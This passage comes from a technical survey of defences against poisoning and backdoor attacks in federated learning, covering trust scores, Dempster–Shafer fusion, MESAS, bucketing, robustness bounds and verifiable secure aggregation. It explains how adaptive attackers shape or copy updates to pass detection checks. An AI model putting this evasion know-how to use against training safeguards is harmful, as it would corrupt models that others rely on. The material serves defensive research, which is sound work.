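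AFA also never discounts old outcomes, so after 50 good rounds a participant can send bad updates for almost 70 rounds before the server blocks it. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a reputation system for federated learning without a central server, discounts old outcomes exponentially. If the counts are multiplied by 0.9 each round before the new outcome is added, the reliability value of a participant with a perfect record falls below 0.5 after seven bad rounds. This is another form of the exponential memory described in the previous section, and it has the same trade-off.

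Bouchiha and Blanc also use exponential memory, applied to a mixture of soft trust and a yes-or-no value for passing the filter. They describe the result as an estimate of how often a robust filter selects the participant. In their simulation, honest participants ended with reputations near 0.8 and attackers near 0.08 with most defences. But they drew each honest participant's results at random using the filter's average false-positive rate, which spreads the errors evenly among honest participants. If the filter rejected the same honest clinic every round, its reputation would fall to the attackers' level.

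One result suggests that part of the conclusion was also built into the simulation. DeepSight flagged nobody in these tests, yet attackers ended at 0.76 and honest participants at 0.97. The gap must therefore come from soft trust, which the simulation apparently set lower for attackers.

### Subjective logic

A Beta mean of 0.5 can describe a newcomer or a participant with 49 good and 49 bad rounds. Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, keeps these cases apart by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

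belief = *g* / (*g* + *b* + 2), disbelief = *b* / (*g* + *b* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*g* + *b* + 2).

The newcomer has an uncertainty of 1, while the other participant has a belief and a disbelief of 0.49 each and an uncertainty of 0.02. To get a single probability, the server calculates belief + *a* · uncertainty, where *a* is the base rate, its estimate before seeing any evidence. With *a* = 0.5, both participants again get 0.5.

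Chen and Zhu (2024), in *TPFL*, use subjective logic differently. Their opinions concern the class of an image rather than the honesty of a participant. The network outputs evidence *eₖ* for each of *K* classes, and

belief in class *k* = *eₖ* / (*K* + total evidence), uncertainty = *K* / (*K* + total evidence).

Chen and Zhu mainly aim to train personalised models that estimate their own uncertainty, but the server also uses the opinions for security. It runs each uploaded model on about 100 images unlike the training data. First it discards models with extreme evidence values, which enlarged weights tend to produce because the output layer is exponential. It then measures how far each remaining model's opinions are from the combined opinions, and discards models whose distances are nearly equal, which Chen and Zhu regard as a sign of coordinated attackers.

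However, two honest models can be equally far from the combined opinion and still have different opinions, just as A and D both have length 1.02 but point in different directions.

Chen and Zhu tested TPFL on uneven CIFAR-10 data, with 10% to 50% of 100 participants malicious, and found it about as safe as existing defences. It was more accurate than those defences before any attack, so much of its advantage comes from personalisation.

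### Dempster–Shafer combination

Dempster–Shafer theory, from which subjective logic developed, also separates ignorance from doubt. Each signal distributes a total mass of 1 among single answers and sets of answers. For a participant, the options are "malicious", "honest" and "either", which means unknown.

Qin, Yang and colleagues, in *Reliable and Interpretable Personalized Federated Learning*, apply the theory to data quality. For each of a participant's samples, their method, RIPFL, calculates a belief mass for every class and a single uncertainty mass, then adds up the uncertainty across the samples. The server selects every participant with low uncertainty and a random few with high uncertainty. This identifies models that make confident predictions, but a model trained on false labels can be just as confident. RIPFL combines local and global evidence by adding them, with a weight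 on the global evidence, instead of using Dempster's rule. Chen and Zhu report that RIPFL failed to converge on non-IID data in their tests.

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses from two signals. Products that agree, or that pair an answer with "unknown", count towards that answer. Products that pair "malicious" with "honest" are conflict. Writing M, H and U for malicious, honest and unknown:

conflict *K* = *m₁*(M) · *m₂*(H) + *m₁*(H) · *m₂*(M),

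combined *m*(M) = [*m₁*(M) · *m₂*(M) + *m₁*(M) · *m₂*(U) + *m₁*(U) · *m₂*(M)] / (1 − *K*).

The formula for *m*(H) has the same form. Suppose a server assigns these masses to D and N, based on the earlier finding that distance favours N while the angle from the honest average slightly favours D.

| Participant and signal | Malicious | Honest | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, distance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
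| D, direction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D, combined | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| N, distance | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| N, direction | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| N, combined | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

For D, the conflict is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.32. The products for "malicious" are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 0.36, and dividing by 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 gives 0.53. N has the same conflict, but its 0.53 is for "honest". The combined masses therefore rate D, the honest clinic, as probably malicious and N, the attacker, as probably honest. This happens because the distance masses were misleading and slightly more decisive, and combination cannot correct misleading input.

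Unknown mass falls from 0.3 to 0.13 even though the signals disagree. Chen and Zhu's fusion formula instead weights each opinion by its certainty, and for two equally certain opinions it returns their average. It would give D 0.4 malicious, 0.3 honest and 0.3 unknown. This result is less decisive, but D and N are still in the wrong order.

### Dependent signals and conflicting ones

Dempster's rule assumes that the signals are independent. Suppose the server adds a second distance measurement that responds to the same unusual data as the first and so gives D the same masses. D's malicious mass then rises from 0.53 to 0.75, although the second measurement adds no new evidence.

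Dependence also weakens voting. If five evaluators each err 20% of the time, a majority errs 5.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when they always err together. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* includes the correlation between evaluators' errors when it calculates the reliability of a majority vote. A server can do the same for signals if it can estimate the correlation between their errors, which requires participants whose honesty is already known.

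Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised a different objection in 1979. Suppose a server considers three explanations for an odd update. One signal assigns 0.99 to an attack and 0.01 to a faulty camera. Another assigns 0.99 to unusual data and 0.01 to a faulty camera. Only the faulty camera gets mass from both, so Dempster's rule assigns it a belief of 1, although each signal gave it only 0.01. The conflict between the signals is 0.9999, but the rule divides by the remaining 0.0001, so the combined result doesn't show how much they disagreed.

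Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each signal gave zero mass to the other's main explanation, which rules that explanation out. If both signals were infallible, the camera really would be the only explanation left. Glenn Shafer's theory allows for fallible sources through discounting, which moves part of each signal's mass to "unknown". If the server moves 10%, the camera's mass drops from 1 to 0.01, and the attack and unusual data get 0.47 each. A small discount removes the paradox, but the server still has to choose its size.

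Ronald Yager proposed in 1987 to stop dividing by 1 − *K* and count the conflicting mass as unknown. D would then get 0.36 malicious, 0.23 honest and 0.41 unknown. This is probably more useful to the server, since a large unknown mass is a reason to collect more evidence before excluding the clinic. But waiting for more evidence isn't an option if the server must decide in the same round.

### Truth discovery

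Truth discovery estimates the correct answer and the reliability of its sources together. Ebron, Zhang and Yang, in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, adapted it for security in a method called FedTruth. The server starts with the average update as its estimate of the truth and then repeats three steps:

1. It computes each update's distance *dᵢ* from the estimate, and its share of the total distance, *pᵢ* = *dᵢ* / (*d₁* + *d₂* + …).
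2. It gives each participant the weight *aᵢ* = *g*(*pᵢ*) / (*g*(*p₁*) + *g*(*p₂*) + …), where *g* is a decreasing function such as 1/*p* or −log *p*.
3. It takes the weighted average of the updates as its new estimate.

Ebron and colleagues found that 5 to 40 repetitions were enough. The method recalculates weights in each round, which avoids a problem they identify in an earlier method, RobustFed. RobustFed used reliability from one round to weight updates in the next, so a participant could behave well in the first round and attack in the second.

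With Euclidean distance and *g*(*p*) = 1/*p*, these steps are an old algorithm for finding the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. In the example with N, the first repetition gives D 7% of the weight and N 10%. By the end, A has about two thirds of the weight, N has 5% and D has 3%, and the combined update is (0.95, 0.20). The model's second weight moves half as far as it should, which is worse than under plain averaging. A real network would give participants less extreme weights, because distances in a million dimensions are nearly equal.

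The paper says that FedTruth makes no specific assumptions about how honest or malicious data are distributed, but it also says that most participants must be reliable and diverse. It offers a proof that the distance between the aggregated result and the honest average is at most the largest distance between any two honest updates. The proof uses only the fact that the weights add up to 1, so it would apply equally to plain averaging, whose result a single attacker can move any distance. The proof wrongly bounds an attacker's distance from honest updates by the distance between honest updates. The geometric median resists a minority of attackers, but this proof doesn't show that.

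In experiments on handwritten digits with ten participants per round, three of them malicious, FedTruth kept the success rate of a backdoor attack built from rare inputs below 10%. The rate was about 20% under FLTrust and above 40% under the median and the trimmed mean.

The best distance depended on the attack. Euclidean and Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences) worked best against enlarged updates, while angle-based distances failed because they ignore an update's length. Angular distance worked best against a backdoor whose trigger was split among the attackers. Ebron and colleagues then tried an equal mixture of angular and Euclidean distance, and the model failed to learn its main task. They call this failure unexpected, and it shows that combining two useful distances doesn't necessarily produce a useful one.

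### Weighting several distances by their covariance

Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, combine measurements in a way that accounts for both their scales and their overlap. For each participant, the server measures the Manhattan and Euclidean distances between the local and global models and the cosine between them. For each measurement, it adds up the participant's absolute differences from all the others. This gives a vector *xᵢ* of three numbers, and the score is

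δ*ᵢ* = √( *xᵢ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *xᵢ* ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of these vectors in the current round. It contains the variance of each number and how strongly each pair varies together. The server removes a fixed share of participants with the highest scores and averages the rest.

Suppose there are only two measurements, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A participant with the values (2, 2) scores 2.1, compared with 2.8 if the two were uncorrelated, because the formula doesn't count overlapping evidence twice. A participant with (2, 0) scores higher, at 4.6, because two measurements that are normally close differ widely.

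Huang and colleagues' argument for including Manhattan distance is weaker than their results. They show that as the number of weights *d* increases, the gap between the nearest and farthest points grows faster for Manhattan distance than for Euclidean distance, by a factor of √*d*. But the Manhattan distances themselves also grow faster by √*d*, so the gap is no larger relative to the distances. Dividing by the covariance removes differences of scale anyway.

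A better reason to use both distances is that together they show how concentrated a change is in a few weights. The changes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a Euclidean length of about 1, but their Manhattan lengths are 1 and about 1.4. With 10,000 weights, a change spread evenly across all of them has 100 times the Manhattan length of a change to one weight with the same Euclidean length. An attacker who limits only the Euclidean length may therefore still produce an unusual combination of the two.

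Huang and colleagues tested this against a backdoor attack that used rare inputs and kept updates close to the global model. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate depended strongly on which measurements the server used and how it combined them.

| Measurements | Combination | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | – | 55.1% |
| Manhattan only | covariance | 64.8% |
| Euclidean only | covariance | 54.1% |
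| Cosine only | covariance | 66.8% |
| Manhattan and cosine | covariance | 6.6% |
| All three | covariance | 3.1% |
| All three | each divided by its maximum | 62.2% |

No measurement worked alone, and all three failed when the server only rescaled them. This is good evidence that the useful information was in the relationship between the measurements. The test had one attacker among ten participants in every tenth round.

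In another test, four of the ten participants were malicious and each used part of the trigger. The attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.0% under Krum and 3.4% under FoolsGold, though both lowered main-task accuracy. Several attackers who share an unusual combination also change the covariance, which can make the combination look more normal.

### Learned trust

A server can also learn how to adjust trust instead of using a fixed formula. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, built such a system for security. It uses three signals: the cosine with the global model, the deviation from the median length, and the change in accuracy on a validation set. The server updates its belief about each participant with Bayes' rule:

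new belief ∝ (probability of the signals if the belief is true) · old belief.

Trust changes by the formula

new trust = old trust · (1 − 0.3 · anomaly + 0.2 · contribution).

A participant with an anomaly score of 1 and no contribution loses 30% of its trust per round and has 17% left after five rounds. A deep Q-network, trained to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time, then increases, reduces or holds each participant's trust. Its reward depends on accuracy, attack success and whether it penalised the right participants. In real use the attackers are unknown, so the network would have to be trained in simulations, which may not resemble real attacks.

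The results give little reason to trust the scores. With ten participants, half of whom took part in each round, the model reached 61.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor succeeded 41.4% of the time. Palit also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system ranks a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest participant. It was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.58 across different degrees of uneven data.

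In a run recorded round by round, this area fell from 0.73 in round 1 to 0.50 in round 50, while attack success rose from 1% to 43%. The gradual accumulation of evidence, which Palit credits for the method's robustness, helps only if each round adds information, and late in training the signals added almost none. The comparison included three other ways of controlling trust but not plain averaging or a fixed defence, so it doesn't show whether learned trust reduced the backdoor at all.

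Accumulating evidence can also magnify a consistent error. If an honest clinic's data make its signals in every round 1.2 times as likely under the server's model of a malicious participant as under its model of an honest one, a server that treats the rounds as independent multiplies the odds that the clinic is malicious by about 9,100 over 50 rounds.

### The base rate of attackers

The probability that a flagged participant is malicious depends on the proportion of all participants who are malicious. Suppose a federation has 10,000 participants, ten of them malicious, and a detector flags 95% of the malicious participants and 5% of the honest ones.

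- Attackers flagged: 0.95 · 10 = 9.5.
- Honest participants flagged: 0.05 · 9,990 = 499.5.
- Share of flagged participants who are malicious: 9.5 / 509 = 1.9%.

About 98% of the flagged participants are honest. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000 for half of them to be malicious. Bouchiha and Blanc measured far higher rates under backdoor attacks, roughly 22% to 47% for the defences that detected anything. At a 25% false-positive rate, only 0.4% of flagged participants in this federation would be malicious.

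Experiments seldom reveal this problem because they include so many attackers. The same detector's flags would be right 89% of the time with six attackers among 20 participants, but 68% of the time with one attacker among ten hospitals.

The combined masses for D and N also leave out the base rate of attackers, so D's 0.53 for "malicious" isn't a 53% probability. If the server adds the base rate as a third source, with 0.001 for "malicious" and 0.999 for "honest", D's malicious mass falls to 0.0014 and N's to 0.0007. The server would then correctly keep the clinic but also keep the attacker.

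Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent from round to round. In that case, 27% of participants flagged in two rounds would be malicious, as would 87% of those flagged in three. But unusual data persist between rounds. If the same 500 honest participants fail the test every time, the malicious share of flagged participants stays at about 2%.

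## Checking several measurements at once, and what an informed attacker can still do

When a server combines its signals into one reliability value, a good result on one signal can make up for a bad result on another. The server can instead check each signal separately and exclude any participant that fails even one check. An adaptive attacker then needs a single update that passes every check and still does harm.

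Making a poisoned update less conspicuous can also make it less effective, a conflict that Krauß and Dmitrienko call the "adversarial dilemma". Shortening the update to pass a length check weakens its effect on the average. Keeping the output layer normal forces a backdoor into earlier layers, where checking each layer separately may reveal it.

Six measurements on each of the 18 main layers of a ResNet-18, and on the whole network, give 114 numbers. The network has about 11 million weights, so countless different updates produce the same 114 numbers. The number of checks alone is therefore little evidence of security, which depends on how hard it is to find one of those updates that also contains a working backdoor.

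Extra checks also flag more honest participants by mistake. If each of six checks wrongly flags 5% of them and the errors are independent, together they flag 26%. The server could exclude only participants that fail all six, which would cause far fewer false positives, but then an attacker would only have to pass one check to avoid exclusion.

### The six measurements in MESAS

MESAS, the defence that Krauß and Dmitrienko proposed in 2023, computes six numbers for each uploaded model:

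- the Euclidean distance from the global model, which is the length of the update
- the cosine distance between the complete local model and the global model
- the number of weights that increased
- the variance of the local model's weights
- the smallest change to any weight that changed at all
- the largest change to any weight

Comparing complete models helps here because an attacker who adjusts an update's length also changes the cosine distance. The largest change can reveal a big shift in a single weight that barely affects the total distance.

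The table applies the measurements to the two-weight example, with global weights of (10, 10).

| Update | Length | Cosine distance | Weights increased | Variance | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 0.0007 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.02 | 0.0007 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
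| N | 0.72 | 0.0012 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

D, the children's clinic, has the same six values as A, an ordinary hospital. N, the careful attacker, falls outside the range of the honest participants on length and largest change. These measurements give a much better result than Krum, which ranked D as the most suspicious.

D does well because four of the measurements (length, count, smallest change and largest change) don't depend on which weights changed. The other two do, but only through the existing global weights, which are equal here. In a real layer with thousands of weights, a harmful set of changes can also have the same four values as a harmless one.

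### Testing for a lopsided distribution

MESAS assumes that honest values lie evenly around the median and treats a lopsided distribution as evidence of an attack. The server proceeds as follows:

1. For each measurement, on each layer and on the whole model, it finds the median and separates the values above it from those below.
2. It calculates how far each value lies from the median and compares the two groups. A t-test compares their means, Levene's test their variances and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test their whole distributions. The server also looks for single values more than three standard deviations out.
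3. If a test gives a significant result, it divides the values into two clusters and marks the participants in the smaller one.
4. After checking all the measurements, it removes the marked participants and starts again with the rest. It stops when no test gives a significant result.

Repeating the check helps when attackers use different methods, because one extreme attack can widen the distribution so much that a milder one looks normal.

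Suppose 11 honest participants have update lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 2.0, and nine attackers each have a length of 3.0. The median is 1.95. The ten values below it lie 0.50 away on average, and the ten above it lie 0.95 away. The t-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.004, so a difference this large would occur by chance in about four cases out of 1,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a *p*-value of about 0.0002. The three-standard-deviation rule flags no participants, because the attackers lie only about one standard deviation above the mean.

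Whether the server acts on these results depends on its significance level. Krauß and Dmitrienko used 0.0001 when all participants had similar, evenly divided data, 0.001 when the classes were uneven in a similar way for everyone, and 0.03 when the class mix varied between participants. In the example, the server would catch the nine attackers at 0.001 or 0.03 but miss them at 0.0001, although their updates are clearly longer than anyone else's.

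The right significance level depends on the data, which the server can't see, so the server has no direct way to choose it. Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge this dependence as the main limitation of MESAS. A significance level is also a threshold, although the paper presents its statistical tests as an improvement on hard thresholds.

A significance level of 0.03 is also lenient for so many tests. Three tests on each of 114 sets of values make 342 tests, so without a correction about ten would be significant by chance, even if every participant were honest and all the distributions were symmetrical. At a level of 0.0001, the expected number of false positives is 0.03. Honest values may not be symmetrical either, because a few hospitals with far more data than the rest would have much longer updates. In the default test every participant had 2,560 pictures, which removed this source of false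 positives.

### Results against adaptive attackers

The default test, described earlier, had nine attackers among 20 participants and used a pixel-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10. All 20 took part, and the network was a ResNet-18 that had already trained for 50 rounds without an attack. The table shows the attack success rate after one attacked round.

| Defence | Default | Output layer kept normal | Distance kept normal | Class mix varies between participants |
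|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 42.94% | 63.54% | 83.74% | 77.37% |
| FoolsGold | 1.85% | 63.54% | 1.85% | 76.03% |
| FLAME | 79.17% | 88.80% | 84.53% | 79.17% |
| Krum | 83.53% | 93.14% | 89.90% | 89.07% |
| FLTrust | 23.08% | 45.54% | 74.71% | 81.61% |
| MESAS | 1.85% | 1.95% | 1.85% | 2.37% |
| Average of the honest models only | 1.85% | 1.85% | 1.85% | 12.71% |

FoolsGold worked perfectly until the attackers kept their output layers normal, and then it gave the same result as no defence. It compares only that layer, so it could no longer detect them. The attackers in this test also poisoned 30% of their pictures instead of 10%, but the extra poison didn't cause the failure, because FoolsGold stayed at 1.85% when they changed only the amount of poison.

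FLAME and Krum did worse than plain averaging even in the default test, because they discarded honest updates that would have diluted the backdoor. Krum's results depend partly on luck, since it keeps only one model. When the attackers rescaled their updates in an otherwise identical test, Krum happened to select an honest model and attack success was 3.98%.

In two columns, MESAS matches the average of the honest models, which suggests that it excluded exactly the nine attackers. In the last column, its attack success rate is well below the 12.71% that averaging all 11 honest models would have given, so it probably excluded some honest models too. This didn't reduce main-task accuracy in that round, which was 37.52%, compared with 32.45% for the honest average. But the table doesn't show which honest participants' data the model lost.

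MESAS excluded more honest participants in a test of a different backdoor, where attackers added the trigger only to pictures that already belonged to the target class, so every label was correct. It limited attack success to 3.71%, but the paper also reports a "false-negative rate" of 81%. The paper's figures for another defence are consistent only if this term means the share of honest participants excluded, which would be nine out of 11 here. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute the problem to one unusual honest model. With nine attackers among 20 participants, a single honest outlier leaves only 10 other honest participants, which is not a majority.

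Two further results don't fit the claim that MESAS outperforms every other defence. When the class mix varied and the attack came in the first round of training, attack success was 41.64% under MESAS and 23.02% under FLTrust. The honest models alone gave 37.97%, so removing every attacker would not have been enough to match FLTrust. FLTrust did better largely because it gave most updates tiny weights and so changed the model very little, which also slows honest training.

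The other result is for SqueezeNet, a smaller network. Attack success was 10.80% under MESAS, 10.32% with no defence and 5.82% for the honest models alone. The paper describes detection in this test as perfect apart from one error, but attack success under MESAS should then have been close to 5.82%.

Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried to defeat MESAS. Their attackers could make both distances and the smallest and largest changes look normal at the same time, but the poisoning then showed in the variance and the count of increased weights. In a few runs the attackers also made the variance look normal, but this greatly reduced main-task accuracy, and they never made the count look normal at the same time.

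The count is difficult to match because it uses only the sign of each change. Small adjustments to a weight usually don't alter that sign, so the count gives ordinary training no direction to follow. This defeats one way of searching for an undetected update, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Krauß and Dmitrienko accept that someone may find a better search method and suggest adding another measurement if that happens.

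These results are the developers' own, from 2023. Later defences still combine evidence, such as GeminiGuard (2025), which uses both weights and internal activations.

### Choosing between defences

A server can choose a defence to suit each round instead of applying all its checks together. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* for cases where the attackers' methods and number are unknown. The attackers may split into groups that use different methods, send decoy models, or change methods between rounds.

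They argue that many defences said to need no knowledge of the attack still depend on assumptions about it. A check on length relies on attackers altering the length, and a check on frequencies relies on them concentrating their changes in certain frequencies. In their case studies, no existing defence guaranteed robustness.

Yue and colleagues report that choosing between defences improved both average and worst-case performance. They then designed a new attack that did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones. It leads the model to weights that are fairly close to the original ones but perform badly, so measuring distance alone cannot reveal the damage. As with the attempts to defeat MESAS, these results apply to particular attacks and defences, and either may improve.

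### Identical uploads from honest and dishonest participants

Some errors remain no matter how many measurements the server combines. Suppose nine participants each report 0 and a tenth reports 10. The correct average is 1 if the tenth participant is honest and 0 if it is an attacker.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same result in both. The correct result is 1 if the tenth participant is honest and 0 if it isn't, so every rule is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. The best compromise is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both.

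Adding more signals can't help, because the server computes all of them from the same uploads. A longer record doesn't help either if the tenth participant would behave the same way in every round whether it was honest or not.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a general version of this result for training. Let δ be the attackers' share of participants. Let ζ² be a limit on how much honest participants differ, measured as the average squared distance between each one's gradient and the honest average. For any training method, there is a case in which the squared length of the gradient that remains at the end is at least

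δζ² / 4.

This gradient would be zero if training had reached the best model for the honest participants. The proof uses the same construction as the example with ten numbers. In one case, a fraction δ of the participants are honest but have unusual data. In the other, they are attackers who behave exactly as if they had those data.

To apply the formula to the ten numbers, suppose each participant's loss is half the squared distance between the model's single weight and the participant's number. Then δ is 0.1 and ζ² can be 10, so the bound is 0.1 · 10 / 4 = 0.25, the square of the 0.5 found above.

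Training for longer doesn't reduce the minimum error. This error grows in proportion to ζ, so it doubles if honest participants differ twice as much. It grows only with the square root of δ, so with the same ζ² and one attacker in 100 instead of one in ten, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

The same ten numbers also produce the limit for aggregation rules given earlier. Suppose the server knows exactly one participant is malicious. If the attacker reported the 10, the honest participants agree perfectly, so a robust rule has to return 0. If the attacker is one of the nine reporting 0, the rule still returns 0, but the honest average is 10/9. The squared error of the rule's result is one eighth of the honest participants' average squared distance from their mean, which is exactly *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for *f* = 1 and *n* = 10.

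### Copying an honest participant

Attackers can also copy an honest participant, which Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack. Several attackers all send the same honest participant's update, so every measurement gives the same value for the copies as for the original.

They tested it on images of handwritten digits with 25 participants, five of whom were attackers. In one version, all participants had similar data. In the other, the images were sorted by digit, so each honest participant had only one or two of the ten digits.

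| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, sorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

When participants had similar data, copying had almost no effect because the copied update was much like everyone else's. With sorted data, the five copies and the original formed a compact group of six. Krum tends to select updates from such groups, so it probably kept choosing one from a participant trained on only one or two digits. Plain averaging did best because it still included all the other participants' updates.

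Similarity checks such as those in FoolsGold and *PRODIGY* might detect the identical updates, but they would also flag the honest original as suspicious. A real attacker would also need to obtain another participant's update, which was assumed to be available in these tests.

An attacker who copies an update can avoid detection and make the model favour one participant's data, but can't plant a backdoor that the copied update doesn't contain. MESAS relies on this trade-off between avoiding detection and doing harm for harmful updates in general, although nobody has shown that every effective backdoor must detectably change at least one of its six measurements.

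### Mixing updates before comparing them

Rules that look for a typical update can fail on varied data even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on sorted digits, with 500 times as many examples of the most common digit as of the rarest. Without any attackers, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. The lower figures correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

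Their remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies its usual rule to the averages. These averages are more alike than the original updates, so the rule is less likely to ignore a participant with rare data. With buckets of two, the median's accuracy in the test without attackers rose to 95.59%. Against copying on sorted data, accuracy rose from 64.27% to 78.60% for the median and from 37.33% to 53.15% for Krum.

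In the two-weight example, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 0.75. Pairing the four honest updates at random and averaging each pair halves this to 0.37 on average, but the result depends on the pairs. The squared distance between the two averages is 0.08 if the server pairs A with B and C with D. If it pairs A with C and B with D, the squared distance is 0.72, so bucketing barely reduces it.

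*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes the general criticism that bucketing offers no guarantee for a single round, and that attackers can do the most damage in the rounds where it fails. The paper proposes mixing each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which gave a lower error than bucketing in its tests.

Bucketing also spreads the attackers' influence, since one poisoned update is enough to spoil a bucket. With five attackers among 25 participants and buckets of two, up to five of the 13 buckets contain an attacker, so attackers who make up 20% of participants can affect 38% of buckets. With nine attackers among 20, as in the MESAS tests, on average about seven of the ten buckets would contain at least one attacker, which is too many for any rule that requires an honest majority of buckets.

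Mixing can't overcome the limit on the ten numbers either. Averaging them in buckets of two gives one 5 and four 0s, whether or not the participant reporting 10 is honest.

### Where the limit does not apply

The lower bound describes a worst case, so the error in any given round may be smaller. Karimireddy and colleagues also identify a condition under which training can still reach the best model.

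The ten participants conflict because one weight can't equal both 0 and 10. A large network may be able to fit everyone's data at once, so that all honest gradients shrink to zero together. Honest participants then agree more and more closely as training continues, and attackers find it harder to stay within their spread. Suppose the average squared difference between honest gradients and their mean is never more than *B*² times the squared length of that mean. The proof then guarantees that the error disappears if

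*B*² < 1 / (60*c*δ),

where *c* is a constant that is smaller for better aggregation rules.

This condition is hard to meet. For the four honest updates in the two-weight example, *B*² is 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35. With one attacker among five participants, δ is 0.2, and even with *c* as low as 1, the limit on *B*² is only 0.08. Karimireddy and colleagues found that measured *B*² fell as networks grew, so larger models come closer to meeting the condition.

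The guarantee doesn't cover backdoors, because it concerns only the loss on honest participants' data. A model can fit every honest participant's data as well as possible and still contain a backdoor. The spare capacity that lets a large network fit everyone's data may also give a backdoor more room. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors in varied data as an open problem and consider only overall accuracy.

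The proof also assumes that the server has only the information participants send. If the server has its own examples showing that 10 is a valid value, it can tell the two cases apart, and the bound doesn't apply. Data that come only from places like the nine participants reporting 0 don't help, so the bound still holds. A server checking the children's clinic would need some trusted data from children.

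The bound doesn't include an estimate of how much a small trusted dataset would help. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests, FLTrust had 100 trusted pictures drawn evenly from all classes. When the class mix varied between participants, the backdoor still succeeded 81.61% of the time.

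## Measuring updates that the server may not see

The server has to read each participant's update to compute the signals described so far, and this can expose the participant's training data. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, note that an observer can reconstruct private training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides the evidence needed to detect an attacker.

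### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose A, D and N from the two-weight example take part in a round. Each pair secretly agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | + (5.0, −3.0) + (−2.0, 7.0) | (4.0, 4.2) |
| D | (0.2, 1.0) | − (5.0, −3.0) + (4.0, 1.0) | (−0.8, 5.0) |
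| N | (0.6, −0.4) | − (−2.0, 7.0) − (4.0, 1.0) | (−1.4, −8.4) |
| Sum | (1.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (1.8, 0.8) |

The sum is correct because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about the updates from the individual messages. For example, N's message is the longest of the three, although its update is the shortest. Real systems calculate modulo a large number, so that a masked value could correspond to any original value. If a participant drops out, the others help the server reconstruct the missing masks.

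The server can still test the combined model, but it can't tell which participant damaged it or clip long updates. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues with 30 participants per round, one attacker planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30.

### Proving that an update is short

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. RoFL combines such proofs with secure aggregation:

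1. Each participant sends a commitment to every entry of its update. A commitment hides a value but prevents the sender from changing it later.
2. The participant adds a proof that the committed values respect a length limit.
3. The server rejects participants whose proofs fail and recovers the sum of the remaining updates.

The limit can apply to the Euclidean length or to the largest single change, which MESAS also measures. The server learns only that the update is within the limit. To choose a limit, it can take 1.5 times the median of the lengths that participants report, since the median tolerates false reports from almost half of them. In the example with M, the limit would be 1.53. M's length of 3.06 would rule out a valid proof, but N would pass, and so would an honest participant's update with every sign reversed.

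For 8,192 entries and a limit on the largest change, a participant took 5.5 seconds to create the proof and the server took 0.57 seconds to check it, on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. The proof was about one megabyte. If time and proof size grow in proportion to the number of weights, each participant would need almost 15 minutes to create a 168-megabyte proof for the CIFAR-10 network, which has 1,310,922 weights, and the server would need 91 seconds to check each proof. A Euclidean limit takes more work because participants must also commit to the square of every entry.

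The server can save work by checking only a random sample of entries, chosen after the participants have committed to them. If it checks 1% of the entries in a large update, it has about a 0.004% chance of missing the violation when 1,000 entries exceed the limit, but a 99% chance when only one does. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack through so few entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. Random checking isn't safe for the Euclidean limit, because one enormous entry could make the sum of squares exceed the modulus and wrap around to a small value.

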